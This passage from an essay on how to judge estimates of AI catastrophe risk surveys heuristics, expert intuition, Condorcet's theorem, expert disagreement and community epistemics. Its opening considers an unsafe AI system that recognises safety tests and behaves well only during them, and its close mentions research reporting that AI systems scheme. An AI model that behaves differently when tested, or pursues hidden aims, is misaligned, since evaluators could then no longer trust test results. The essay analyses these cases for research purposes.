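If the unsafe system recognises 95% of tests, more testing still helps, and 1,000 passes would favour the safe system by about 150 to 1. If it recognises all of them, no number of passes is evidence of safety. A tester who didn't know that it recognised every test could become more confident with each pass while learning nothing about its safety, despite working harder than a careless colleague who stopped after ten.

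As long as such a tester has no reason to suspect that systems can recognise tests, she is in much the same position as Vicki, who had no hint of the deception. Once the tester has read that some can, even a mentalist would say that her evidence doesn't support great confidence, because what she has read is part of that evidence. She could make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or compare the results with records of how the system behaves outside tests. If she did neither and a catastrophe followed, she wouldn't have Vicki's excuse.

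A warner can misuse the same discovery. If he dismisses every good result as a pretence and treats every bad one as the system's true behaviour, no test could count against his view, and he is in no better position than Roxanne with her fuel gauge. Bad results can mislead too, because a system that recognises an artificial test might misbehave only there. As Miller's case suggested, the warner and the sceptic should both say in advance what would change their minds.

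## Reasoning methods that fit their environment, and what novelty does to them

Counting successful tests works well for an AI system that can't recognise a test and badly for one that can, even though the method is the same. Ecological rationality is the view that a method is rational to the extent that it fits the environment where people use it. On this view, we can't judge Ben's way of estimating risk without considering the environment where he uses it.

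### Rules of thumb and their surroundings

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people don't have the time or knowledge to work out every consequence of every option. Even in chess, where a best move always exists, nobody can calculate it in a reasonable time. People use approximate methods instead. A house-hunter may decide what would be good enough and buy the first house that meets her standard.

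Simon's theory had two parts, the limits of the human mind and the structure of the environment. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, the psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) complain that their colleagues neglected the second part, which they reintroduce with the term "ecological rationality". They call a heuristic, or rule of thumb, ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the structure of an environment.

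They also judge a heuristic by how well it works in the world, not by whether it obeys the laws of logic and probability. This puts them close to the reliabilists, but they stress that a rule can work well in one environment and badly in another. For instance, a doctor named Sandra uses a rule for heart attack patients that is more accurate than some complex statistical methods. But if most patients began taking a harmless drug that lowered their blood pressure, the same rule would classify many low-risk patients as high-risk.

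### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a family of simple rules that includes one called take-the-best. People can use it to decide which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They rely on cues, which are yes-or-no facts about each city. The validity of a cue is

correct inferences using the cue / possible inferences using the cue

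Suppose that in 100 pairs of cities, one city has a football team in the top league and the other doesn't. If the city with the team is larger in 85 of those pairs, the cue has a validity of 0.85. Someone using take-the-best then follows three steps:

1. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
2. If only one city has the feature, stop and choose that city.
3. Otherwise go on to the next most valid cue, and guess if the cues run out.

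Here is an invented pair of cities:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition centre | 0.90 | No | No |
| Top-league football team | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| University | 0.70 | No | Yes |
| Airport | 0.65 | No | Yes |

The exhibition centre doesn't distinguish the cities, but only A has a football team, so the person chooses A and stops. She never finds out that B has a university and an airport and A has neither. Someone who counted the cues would have chosen B by two to one.

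In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with more thorough methods on 20 sets of real data from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The most sophisticated competitor was multiple regression, a statistical method that gives every cue the weight that best fits the known cases and then adds the cues up. The researchers used part of each data set to fit the methods and kept the rest to test them. Todd and Gigerenzer report the average results:

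| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Take-the-best with cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Counting the cues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new cases, while take-the-best's fell by only four. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall asking audiences to predict this result. Experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do five to ten points worse than regression, and none predicted that it would do better.

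Three points is a small margin, and no one can tell from an average over 20 data sets which method to use on the next one. But the result refutes the common assumption that people use simple rules only to save effort and would always be more accurate if they used all the information they had.

### Why a simple rule can predict better

Statisticians explain results like this by dividing a method's expected squared error into three parts:

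expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's average prediction, across many samples of data, would be from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions would change from one sample to the next. Noise is the random variation in the outcomes, which no method can remove.

Suppose a ferry manager wants to predict how many passengers will turn up on Saturdays and on Sundays. The true averages are 102 and 98, though she doesn't know this, and the daily numbers vary around them with a variance of 100. She has records for four weekends. A simple rule is to average all eight days and predict that number for both Saturdays and Sundays. A more flexible rule is to average the Saturdays and Sundays separately.

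The simple rule predicts 100 on average, which is two passengers off on either day, so its squared bias is 4. Because it averages eight days, its variance is 100/8, or 12.5. The flexible rule has no bias, but it averages only four days at a time, so its variance is 25. With the noise added, the simple rule has an expected error of 116.5 and the flexible rule 125. The simple rule predicts better even though it leaves out a real difference between the two days, because four weekends are too few to measure such a small difference.

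The first row of this table gives that calculation, and the others change the environment:

| Environment | Simple rule (bias² + variance + noise) | Flexible rule (bias² + variance + noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of 102 and 98 | 4 + 12.5 + 100 = 116.5 | 0 + 25 + 100 = 125 |
| Averages of 110 and 90 | 100 + 12.5 + 100 = 212.5 | 0 + 25 + 100 = 125 |
| Records from 102 and 98, but the averages then fall to 52 and 48 | 2,504 + 12.5 + 100 = 2,616.5 | 2,500 + 25 + 100 = 2,625 |

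In the second row, the ferry serves a town with a Saturday market, so the difference between the days is large and the flexible rule does much better. In the third, a bridge opens just after the manager finishes collecting her records, and half her passengers start driving across. The simple rule is still ahead by 8.5, but its error is more than 20 times what it was. More of the old records wouldn't help much, because they reduce only the variance, and both rules would still predict about 50 passengers too many.

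The best rule also depends on how many records the manager has. In the first environment, the flexible rule overtakes the simple one once she has 13 weekends. In a real example, Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to 30-day samples of London's daily temperatures in 2000. Curves with more bends always fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly smooth curve predicted the other days best, because curves with many bends also fitted chance variation in the sample. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) discuss a rule for businesses that counts customers as lost if they have bought nothing for nine months. The rule is crude and probably has a high bias, but it has only one number to estimate, which keeps its variance low.

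Simplicity doesn't always help, even with little data. Gigerenzer and Brighton built artificial environments in which they knew exactly how the cues related to the answer. In one, take-the-best had no bias, yet a more laborious version that allowed for overlap between cues predicted better. In another, take-the-best did better. Hogarth and Karelaia call the areas in which heuristics work "regions of rationality", and calculate these regions for several rules.

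Someone estimating an unprecedented risk has few relevant records, which is a reason to prefer a simple method. But if the risk comes from something really new, she may also be like the manager whose bridge has just opened. In that case, what has changed matters much more than whether her method is simple or flexible.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Besides applying rules, Ben has to decide how much weight an argument deserves, and people often do this by intuition. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuition commonly failed, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often worked. They spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They conclude in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains regular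 cues to what is going on and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some can detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests show it. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs they relied on, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who had worked only with adults might therefore have had excellent intuitions about her own patients and dangerous ones about newborns, and the two might have felt the same to her. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct.

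Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting at the other extreme. In research published in 2005, Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame this failure on the environment more than the experts, because history depends on too many accidents. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They conclude that the cues available to long-range political forecasters have almost no validity. This is probably too strong, since specialists in the later study by Tetlock and colleagues beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons up to 25 years ahead.

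Many professionals are skilled at only part of their work. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman thinks this helps explain overconfidence, because professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks and very little on long-term ones. An AI researcher who can tell at a glance why a training run failed may be just as sure of her intuition about whether people will lose control of AI, though she has had no practice at judging that.

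These conditions apply to intuition, not to every kind of reasoning. Astronomers have never had feedback on a forecast of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, but they don't need intuition about such impacts because they can calculate. Ben's arithmetic and published arguments can be sound even if his intuitions are worthless. The conditions count against the steps he accepts only because they seem right to him, and against the same kind of step in the reasoning of someone who gives 0.5%.

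### Kind and wicked environments

In the early twentieth century, a doctor in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted the disease. He was always right because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting his patients. Robin Hogarth called environments like this "wicked" because people learn the wrong lesson from their experience in them.

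Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, distinguish the setting in which someone acquires information from the setting in which she uses it. They call a learning environment kind if the information in the two settings matches closely, and wicked if it doesn't. In a wicked environment, feedback may be misleading or missing. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, add that many errors occur because people assume a match without noticing.

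Unlike the doctor's predictions, which made themselves true, a successful warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If Ben warns of a fault in an AI system and engineers repair it, nothing happens and he seems to have raised a false alarm. A reassurance can also turn out false because people relax their precautions in response to it.

Questions about AI range from fairly kind to very wicked:

| Question | Feedback | Match between practice and use |
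|---|---|---|
| What will AI systems score on an existing test next year? | Clear, within months | Usually close |
| When will AI be able to do a particular job? | After years, and people may dispute whether it has happened | Partial |
| How much harm will recoverable accidents and misuse cause? | Only when someone notices and reports the harm | Partial, since large accidents may have different causes from small ones |
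| Will people permanently lose control of AI? | None in time to learn from it | Unknown |

Forecasters can practise on the first question every few months and learn from their mistakes. They can also learn how companies respond to warnings and how quickly engineers find faults by practising on recoverable accidents, which also helps with the last question.

### Extending a trend or asking an expert

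If intuition is weak, forecasters can replace it with a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with those of mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. Much of the rules' advantage comes from applying the same weights every time, whereas people weight weak cues differently from day to day.

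Extending a trend is about the simplest forecasting formula. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat it in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, but that comparison covered every resolved question, so it doesn't show how trend extension would have done on the AI questions alone. Both groups underestimated AI progress, so it would be unwise to trust a forecaster's feeling that progress is about to slow over a trend that has held for several years, unless she can point to a cause. The same applies if she feels that progress is about to speed up.

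But forecasters can extend the same figures in different ways. Suppose the longest task that AI systems can reliably complete would take a person 10 minutes in one year, 20 minutes in the next and 40 in the year after that. These figures are invented. One forecaster notices that the length has doubled every year, and another that it rose by 20 minutes in the latest year. This is what they predict:

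| | Doubling every year | Adding 20 minutes every year |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 80 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Two years ahead | 160 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Five years ahead | 1,280 minutes, or about 21 hours | 140 minutes |

The two forecasts are fairly close after one year, and feedback would soon show which was better. After five years, one is more than nine times the other. A longer history would help the forecasters choose between the two trends, but they still wouldn't know whether the one they chose would continue. Test scores capped at 100% cause a different problem, because they have to stop rising even if the systems keep improving.

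Kahneman and Klein list several conditions for relying on a formula, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and little chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Predicting next year's test scores meets these conditions reasonably well, unlike predicting a permanent loss of control over AI. A forecaster who extrapolates from the fact that this has never happened will predict that it never will. Another could extend the rise in AI abilities past the human level and conclude that people are bound to lose control. Extending trends gives neither forecaster a way to determine which trend matters.

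### Whether simple methods survive novelty

The same problem affects ecological rationality in general. Whether a method fits depends on the environment, so anyone who doesn't know the environment can't know whether the method fits. People may be able to say afterwards which method suited the new conditions, but forecasters need to choose one beforehand.

Suppose the ferry manager has records from when the averages were 102 and 98, and knows only that something is about to change. If Saturdays rise to 110 and Sundays fall to 90, the flexible rule will do better, with an expected error of 189 against the simple rule's 212.5. If Saturdays fall to 90 and Sundays rise to 110, the simple rule's error will still be 212.5, but the flexible rule's will be 269. She can't choose between the rules without some idea of what the change will be. A reliabilist judging Ben is in a similar position. She already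 had trouble deciding how to classify his reasoning, and now she also has to decide what sort of future to imagine him using it in.

Todd and Gigerenzer can reply that simple rules are robust because they use only a few of the strongest cues, and strong cues tend to last. In northern places, April is likely to bring showers every year, whereas the flowers in May depend on rain, temperature, insects and much else that varies. A person who relies only on the strong cues can therefore cope with "a degree of environmental change".

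This is plausible, but the contest on 20 data sets didn't test it. The new cases came from the same data sets as the known ones. When the researchers tested what they had learned from some German cities on others, the country and its football league were the same. The results show that take-the-best protects against variance, the error that comes from the accidents of a small sample. A change like the opening of the bridge adds bias instead, and simplicity offers no general protection against that. People use "robust" for both kinds of protection, so they can easily take evidence of the first as evidence of the second.

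A better test would use one environment for learning and a different one for prediction. Researchers could develop rules for estimating danger from the history of steam boilers and railways, then apply them to aviation and nuclear power. If the same few rules kept doing well with each new technology, that would be some reason to trust them with AI. The tournament offers a little evidence of this kind, since its participants made their forecasts in 2022 and the world then had time to change. The simple rules did well, but only over about three years and mostly on subjects that changed slowly.

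One rule of thumb does work in very different environments. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball player catches a high ball without calculating where it will land. He fixes his eyes on it and adjusts his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. Dogs catching Frisbees and bats chasing insects also keep a constant angle. Wind and spin hardly matter, because the runner can see at every moment whether the angle has changed and correct his speed. The rule is robust more because of this continuous feedback than because it is simple, and it wouldn't help a spectator predict where the ball would land.

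Governments could copy the player by letting companies release more capable AI systems only in small steps, and by adjusting the rules after each one. This requires less foresight than estimating the probability of a catastrophe years in advance. But it works only if every mistake leaves time for a correction, and Ana and Ben disagree about whether a loss of control would leave any.

Neither Ana nor Ben can show that their method fits the future, but they can identify the assumptions behind it. Klein devised the premortem, an exercise in which members of a project team imagine that their plan has been a disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. Ana could imagine learning that 0.5% had been far too low, and might write that she had learned her habits from political crises, most of which fade away. Ben could imagine learning that 15% had been far too high, and might write that he had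 underestimated how quickly engineers find and repair faults. They should also imagine that Ana's figure had been too high and Ben's too low. They can't learn from these lists how likely each mistake is, but they may find assumptions that other people can check, such as how often engineers have found serious faults before a system's release.

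## Judging communities instead of individuals

Ana and Ben may overlook weak assumptions in their own reasoning that people with other backgrounds would notice. They also learned most of what they know about AI from other people. It therefore makes sense to apply both standards to communities. A community may meet a standard that its members don't meet individually.

### Practices that produce true beliefs

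Social reliabilism, developed mainly by Alvin Goldman, evaluates social practices and groups by how well they produce true beliefs. In *Systems-oriented social epistemology*, Goldman (2007) judges institutions by their consequences for what people believe. In a 1999 book, he had proposed judging a practice by whether it raises people's average credence in the true answers to the questions that interest them.

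Suppose three ministers have credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 that a dam is unsafe. After a public hearing with engineers, their credences are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The hearing has raised their average credence in the truth from 0.5 to 0.7 if the dam is unsafe, but lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3 if the dam is safe. A critic can't tell from one hearing whether hearings are a good practice, and so has to look at many. For AI catastrophe, the critic again has to decide which other questions are similar enough to count.

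Sanford Goldberg extends reliabilism to testimony, which covers what people learn from others' speech or writing. Reliabilists have usually considered only the processes inside the believer's head. Suppose two equally careful people each read a convincing report on the safety of an AI system. An honest tester wrote one report, and a fraud invented the figures in the other. Nothing in the readers' heads distinguishes the two cases. Goldberg counts the writer's thinking as part of the process that produces the reader's belief, so on his view only the belief based on the honest report comes from a reliable process. If Goldberg is right, the reliability of Ben's method depends partly on hundreds of researchers Ben has never met.

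### When a group's belief is justified

On Goldman's account of groups, a group's belief is generally better justified the more of its members justifiably believe the same thing and the fewer justifiably reject it. Jennifer Lackey objects that the members' reasons may contradict one another. In a case like hers, 60 of a museum's 100 guards believe that a colleague is planning a theft. Twenty have evidence that Albert is planning it alone, 20 that Bernard is, and 20 that Cecil is. All 60 may be justified, but they can't combine their reasons without contradiction. One could reply that three separate leads still make a theft more likely than no leads would.

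Her other objection concerns evidence that members haven't shared. Suppose five engineers each start with a credence of 2% that an AI system is dangerous. Each then sees a different warning sign that is twice as likely to appear if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, and raises her credence to about 4%. They vote unanimously that the system is safe. But if the signs are independent, all five together are 32 times as likely if the system is dangerous, and pooling them would raise the credence to about 40%. Each engineer is justified in thinking the system is safe, but the group would be foolish to rely on their vote. A group could miss reassuring evidence in the same way.

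Lackey therefore requires that the members' reasons be coherent, and that the group's belief would survive if they disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, objects to her account but still emphasizes evidence, holding that a group's belief is justified if the group responds responsibly to its total evidence. This applies the responsibility standard to groups. Under this standard, a critic can check whether the engineers shared and discussed their evidence without knowing whether the system is dangerous.

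### How a group can be more accurate than its members

Groups can gain accuracy even from a simple vote. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The group is right 78% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. With 11 members the figure rises to 92%, and with 101 it is above 99.9%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in the eighteenth century. Larger groups do worse, however, when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 25% of the time in a group of 11 and 2% of the time in a group of 101.

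The gain depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose that on half of all questions, everyone simply repeats the same newspaper, which is right 70% of the time, and that they judge independently on the rest. Each member is still right 70% of the time, but the majority does much less well:

| | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always independent | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |
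| Same newspaper on half the questions | 74% | 81% | 85% |
| Same newspaper on every question | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, no number of extra members can take the group above 85%.

Groups that average probabilities face a similar limit. If each member's error has a variance of *s*² and any two members' errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the error in the average of *n* members is

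*s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

When the correlation *r* between people's errors is 0.5, the average of 100 estimates has about the same variance as the average of two estimates with independent errors. People who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe mostly read the same papers and test results, so many of their estimates may provide little more evidence than a few.

Condorcet's result also requires that the members judge better than chance, and no one can check whether they do when the event is unprecedented.

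### A novice and two experts

An outsider who can't rely on numbers may have to decide which experts to trust. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could do this when two apparent experts disagree and the novice has no opinion of his own on the subject, or none he trusts. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people, and who can use what she knows to answer new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and the main opinions about it thoroughly, even if her own opinion is wrong. Ben's five years of study have probably made him an expert in the weaker sense, though not necessarily in the stronger one.

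Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that a novice could use:

| Evidence | What could favour one expert | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | She answers all her rival's objections, and he can't answer hers | A well-coached speaker can seem better informed than she is |
| Agreement from other experts | Most of them take her side | They may all be following one person |
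| Other experts' appraisals, including qualifications | They rate her more highly | They may share her mistakes |
| Interests and biases | Only her rival gains if people believe him | A whole field may have the same bias |
| Track records | She has been right more often | The novice may not be able to check her past answers |

Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. In that analysis, 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

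Goldman treats agreement most carefully. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. A novice who starts out 50% confident in the claim should move to 80% when he learns that she accepts it. If an equally good expert independently reaches the same conclusion, the novice should move to 94%. But if the second person is a disciple who believes whatever the first expert does, the novice should stay at 80%, however many such disciples there are. Goldman proves that a follower who only sometimes agrees with the first expert also adds no evidence, if he is as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right.

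Agreement adds evidence when the second person would have caught at least some of the first person's mistakes. Suppose he agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong. A novice who was 80% confident that she was right should then become 86% confident. He can check her claim by doing his own experiment or by looking for flaws in her reasons. Anyone impressed that Ben's colleagues also say 15% should therefore ask whether they would have noticed if he had made a mistake. If they would not, their agreement adds no evidence, and the same would be true if they all said 0.5%.

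Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later become easy for anyone to check. In 2001 few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something others don't.

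Fan (2026), in *Regulating Strategic Track-Record Building*, finds in mathematical models that records help novices, but that an expert can still take advantage of a novice by building her record strategically, even if the novice knows the whole record. In these models, only institutional rules solve the problem. A forecasting tournament has one such rule if the organisers choose the questions. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and recommends giving up the search for a way for novices to settle disputes between experts.

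### Cognitive islands

In some fields, a novice can't judge anyone's track record. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field obvious if ordinary people can recognise success in it. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic has made his car start. In a subtle field, only experts can recognise good work. Number theory is probably subtle, since most people can't tell a good proof from nonsense.

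Novices can still assess a subtle field if it is linked to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work, so outsiders have some reason to trust particle physicists. A field that is subtle and isolated from obvious ones is a cognitive island, where people need expertise to recognise an expert. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the most likely examples. He uses the term "cognitive swamp" for a near-island, where tests exist but are hard for outsiders to interpret. High-end finance may have been one before the mortgage crash.

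Judging the risk of an AI catastrophe also looks like a swamp, even though it is linked to building AI systems that visibly work. Nuclear engineers use particle physics to build reactors, but a company can build a working AI system without correctly estimating the chance that people will lose control of it. These systems' success is good evidence that their builders understand how to make them, but much weaker evidence that they are good judges of catastrophe.

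Michael Cholbi argues that nobody can use moral experts, because novices can't identify them and experts don't need them. Nguyen replies that most people fall between the two. A partial expert can notice that a friend reaches the same conclusions faster, or that an adviser keeps giving arguments that she accepts after thinking them over. She then has reason to think the other person is better at moral reasoning than she is, even though she had to use her own judgment to find this out.

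If someone's judgment is bad to begin with, she will choose bad advisers, who will confirm her mistakes and make her more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Unlike accounts of echo chambers that blame manipulative broadcasters or lazy audiences, his doesn't require anyone to have an intellectual vice. A person who sincerely looks for the best advisers, listens to them and corrects herself when they disagree can still go further and further wrong. If AI risk is close to being an island, this could happen to conscientious people whether they start out alarmed or dismissive. Each side would also reject the other's list of experts, so they couldn't appoint a panel to settle the dispute.

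One possible remedy is to listen to everyone without trying to select the experts. Nguyen reports that Bert Baumgaertner tried this in computer models and found that it led to the truth only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

### Huang's simulation

If outsiders can't identify the experts, they might hope that the experts can identify one another. In *Track Records*, Huang tests this with a simulation in which the task should be easy, because all the simulated researchers, or agents, work on the same question and can see everyone's complete and correctly scored track record.

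The agents are trying to find out how often a coin lands heads. There are six possible answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In each round, every agent tosses the coin once and revises her credences in the six answers. Agents differ from one another in three ways:

- **Noise.** An agent's response to her own tosses departs at random from the one Bayes' rule requires. The standard deviation of these departures is between 0 and 0.2, depending on the agent.
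- **Reliance on others.** Her new credence is *c* × (the credence from her own toss) + (1 − *c*) × (her informants' average credence), where *c* is between 0 and 1.
- **Selectiveness.** Her informants are the agents with the best track records. The strictest agents consult the top 5% of the community and the most open-minded consult the top half.

Agents hear their informants' credences but not the tosses behind them. An agent's track record is her average Brier score for predicting each toss. For example, if she gives the answers 20% and 40% a credence of 0.5 each, she predicts heads with a probability of 30%.

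Huang compared this community with a baseline in which agents rank one another by track record but form their beliefs only from their own tosses. She measured the average accuracy of the agents' credences and the correlation between agents' accuracy and their standing in the community. An agent has high standing if many others would choose her as an informant, especially others who are good at picking well-regarded informants. Huang reported results for 100 rounds and averaged the correlations over 600 runs.

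When agents not only watched one another but also listened to those with the best records, the community became less accurate on average and much worse at recognising its most accurate members. Huang attributes this to early luck. After a few tosses, some agents have excellent records by chance, and because everyone can see those records, many agents move towards their opinions. Later tosses should expose the mistake, but by then the agents' opinions are so similar that their records hardly differ.

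Huang gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and two agents who predict 70% and 72%. The better agent's average advantage is 0.0004 per toss. By the formula used earlier to compare forecasters F and G, the better agent would need about 5,700 tosses for a 95% chance of having the better record if both agents predicted the same tosses, and more than a million if they predicted separate ones. Huang points out that when agents differ so little, it also matters less which of them people trust. The more serious problem is that the agents may all have settled near the wrong answer.

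She then tried two remedies:

| Community | Whom agents listen to | Average accuracy | Match between standing and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nobody | Higher than with testimony from the start | Strongest overall |
| Testimony | Those with the best records, from the start | Lowest | Weakest overall |
| More patience | Those with the best records, from toss 51 | Much better once they start listening | Reaches the baseline level at toss 51, then weakens |
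| Less monopoly | Half choose by record and half at random | Somewhat better than testimony | Better than testimony |

Patience worked better than reducing the leaders' influence, because agents who choose informants at random sometimes listen to people who are badly wrong. Both remedies are hard to apply. Scientists can't always wait for long records, and each does better by consulting the best performers, even if the community would benefit if some didn't.

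The simulation doesn't show that following track records usually does harm. Huang discusses a more optimistic model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which agents slowly learn how many people to consult and which ones. The most reliable agents end up studying the world while the others listen to them. Huang's agents also share only their conclusions. If a community of 30 had pooled its tosses, it would have had 3,000 after 100 rounds, and an agent could have checked a leader's opinion against the evidence for it.

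People who study AI catastrophe can't use the patient remedy, because they have no tosses to wait for. Someone famous for an early correct prediction about AI progress might therefore influence other people's estimates of catastrophe for decades. But researchers can record their own estimates before they hear anyone else's, as participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. This preserves some of the variety that Huang's agents lost.

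### When less communication helps

In 2007 Kevin Zollman published a model in which sharing evidence could itself lead a community to the wrong conclusion. His agents try to learn which of two coins lands heads more often. In each round, an agent tosses the coin she thinks is better and updates her beliefs using her own result and those of the agents connected to her. Huang reports that communities with few connections were more likely to agree on the right coin than communities in which everyone shared results widely.

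Suppose the coins are medical treatments and the new one is slightly better. If its first few patients happen to do badly and every doctor hears about it, they may all return to the old treatment. Then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the news reaches only a few doctors, others will keep using the new treatment and may discover that it works. But a community with few connections takes longer to agree. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found that the benefit appears only when the problem is difficult, for example when the treatments differ little and each doctor sees few patients.

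Zollman's result depends on people abandoning one of the options. Huang's agents never stop tossing their only coin, so her result has a different cause. Researchers on AI risk could all mistakenly stop investigating a possible danger after a few reassuring results, or a promising safety method after a few failures.

### Open criticism as a standard

Helen Longino proposed standards for communities that don't depend on counting their true beliefs. She argued that evidence supports a theory only with the help of background assumptions, which people often can't see because everyone around them shares them. Criticism from people with other assumptions can bring them into the open. For Longino, objectivity therefore belongs mainly to communities, and a community has it to the degree that it meets four norms:

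1. It has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. Its members respond to criticism, and their beliefs change over time as a result.
3. It has public standards to which critics can appeal.
4. It practises "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that a view doesn't win because its supporters are powerful, though members may differ in knowledge and ability.

These norms resemble the traits that responsibilists look for in a person, but a community could meet them even if some of its members were stubborn. Two rivals who never admit a mistake may still expose each other's mistakes to everyone else. In her later work, Longino counts a claim as knowledge only if it survives criticism of this kind and fits the world well enough for people's purposes.

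One could value her norms for their own sake. It seems unfair to ignore someone for lacking a prestigious post, and people whose lives are at risk from a technology have a claim to be heard about it. These are reasons to let people take part in decisions about AI, but they don't show that a community's estimate of 15% is more likely to be right than an isolated researcher's estimate of 0.5%. People can admire a way of inquiring without relying on its conclusions, as in Montmarquet's example of Galileo.

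Goldman's analysis of agreement provides the best case for the norms as a means to truth. He suggests that novices who expect scientists to criticise one another's views may presume that the scientists are partly independent. If a colleague would have attacked Ben's argument on finding a flaw in it, his acceptance is evidence for the argument. His acceptance is much weaker evidence if criticism would damage his career. Engineers who discuss their evidence openly are also more likely to combine their five warning signs.

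The simulations support this less clearly. Huang's community did somewhat better when half its agents ignored reputation, which resembles tempered equality, but it gained less from this than from waiting. In Zollman's model, which seems to count against open communication, the doctors share results but don't criticise one another. A critic might have told them that they had abandoned the new treatment after too few patients. The models therefore don't test whether the kind of criticism Longino recommends makes communities more accurate.

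Her norms are also harder to apply on a cognitive island. Tempered equality allows a community to give less authority to people who know less, so someone has to decide who knows less. A community that expects an AI catastrophe and a community that doubts one may each sincerely regard the other as uninformed. Each could then hold lively debates in which nobody with standing questions the assumption that all its members share. Outsiders can look for signs of this without knowing the right answer, by checking whether the community publishes replies to its most hostile informed critics and whether any of those critics has ever led it to give up a belief that most of its members held.

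## What is known about the communities that study AI risk

People who warn of an AI catastrophe form a fairly recognisable community, with its own websites, training programmes and funders. Doubters are more scattered, and include academics, engineers at AI companies and critics who care more about present harms. Researchers have measured what people on both sides believe and, to some extent, which of them answer surveys. Claims about how people join and leave these communities, and how the communities treat dissent, come mostly from interviews, journalism and argument.

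### Shared friends, funders and websites

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community, which researches how to prevent AI from causing serious harm. They describe how its members develop and spread ideas through online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A newcomer could therefore get career advice, a research topic and a first estimate of the risk from people who all know one another. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that members rely heavily on trust and reputation and may come to think alike. They didn't measure how similar members' errors are. They also chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so their work can't show whether sceptics are more independent.

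Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the AI safety community's funding and social ties. From January 2024, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, gave more than $205 million to groups preparing for advanced AI. Many researchers live, work and socialise together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer also quotes critics who say that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers reporting that AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue their own aims. If the critics are right, these papers are weaker evidence than the same number from unconnected laboratories.

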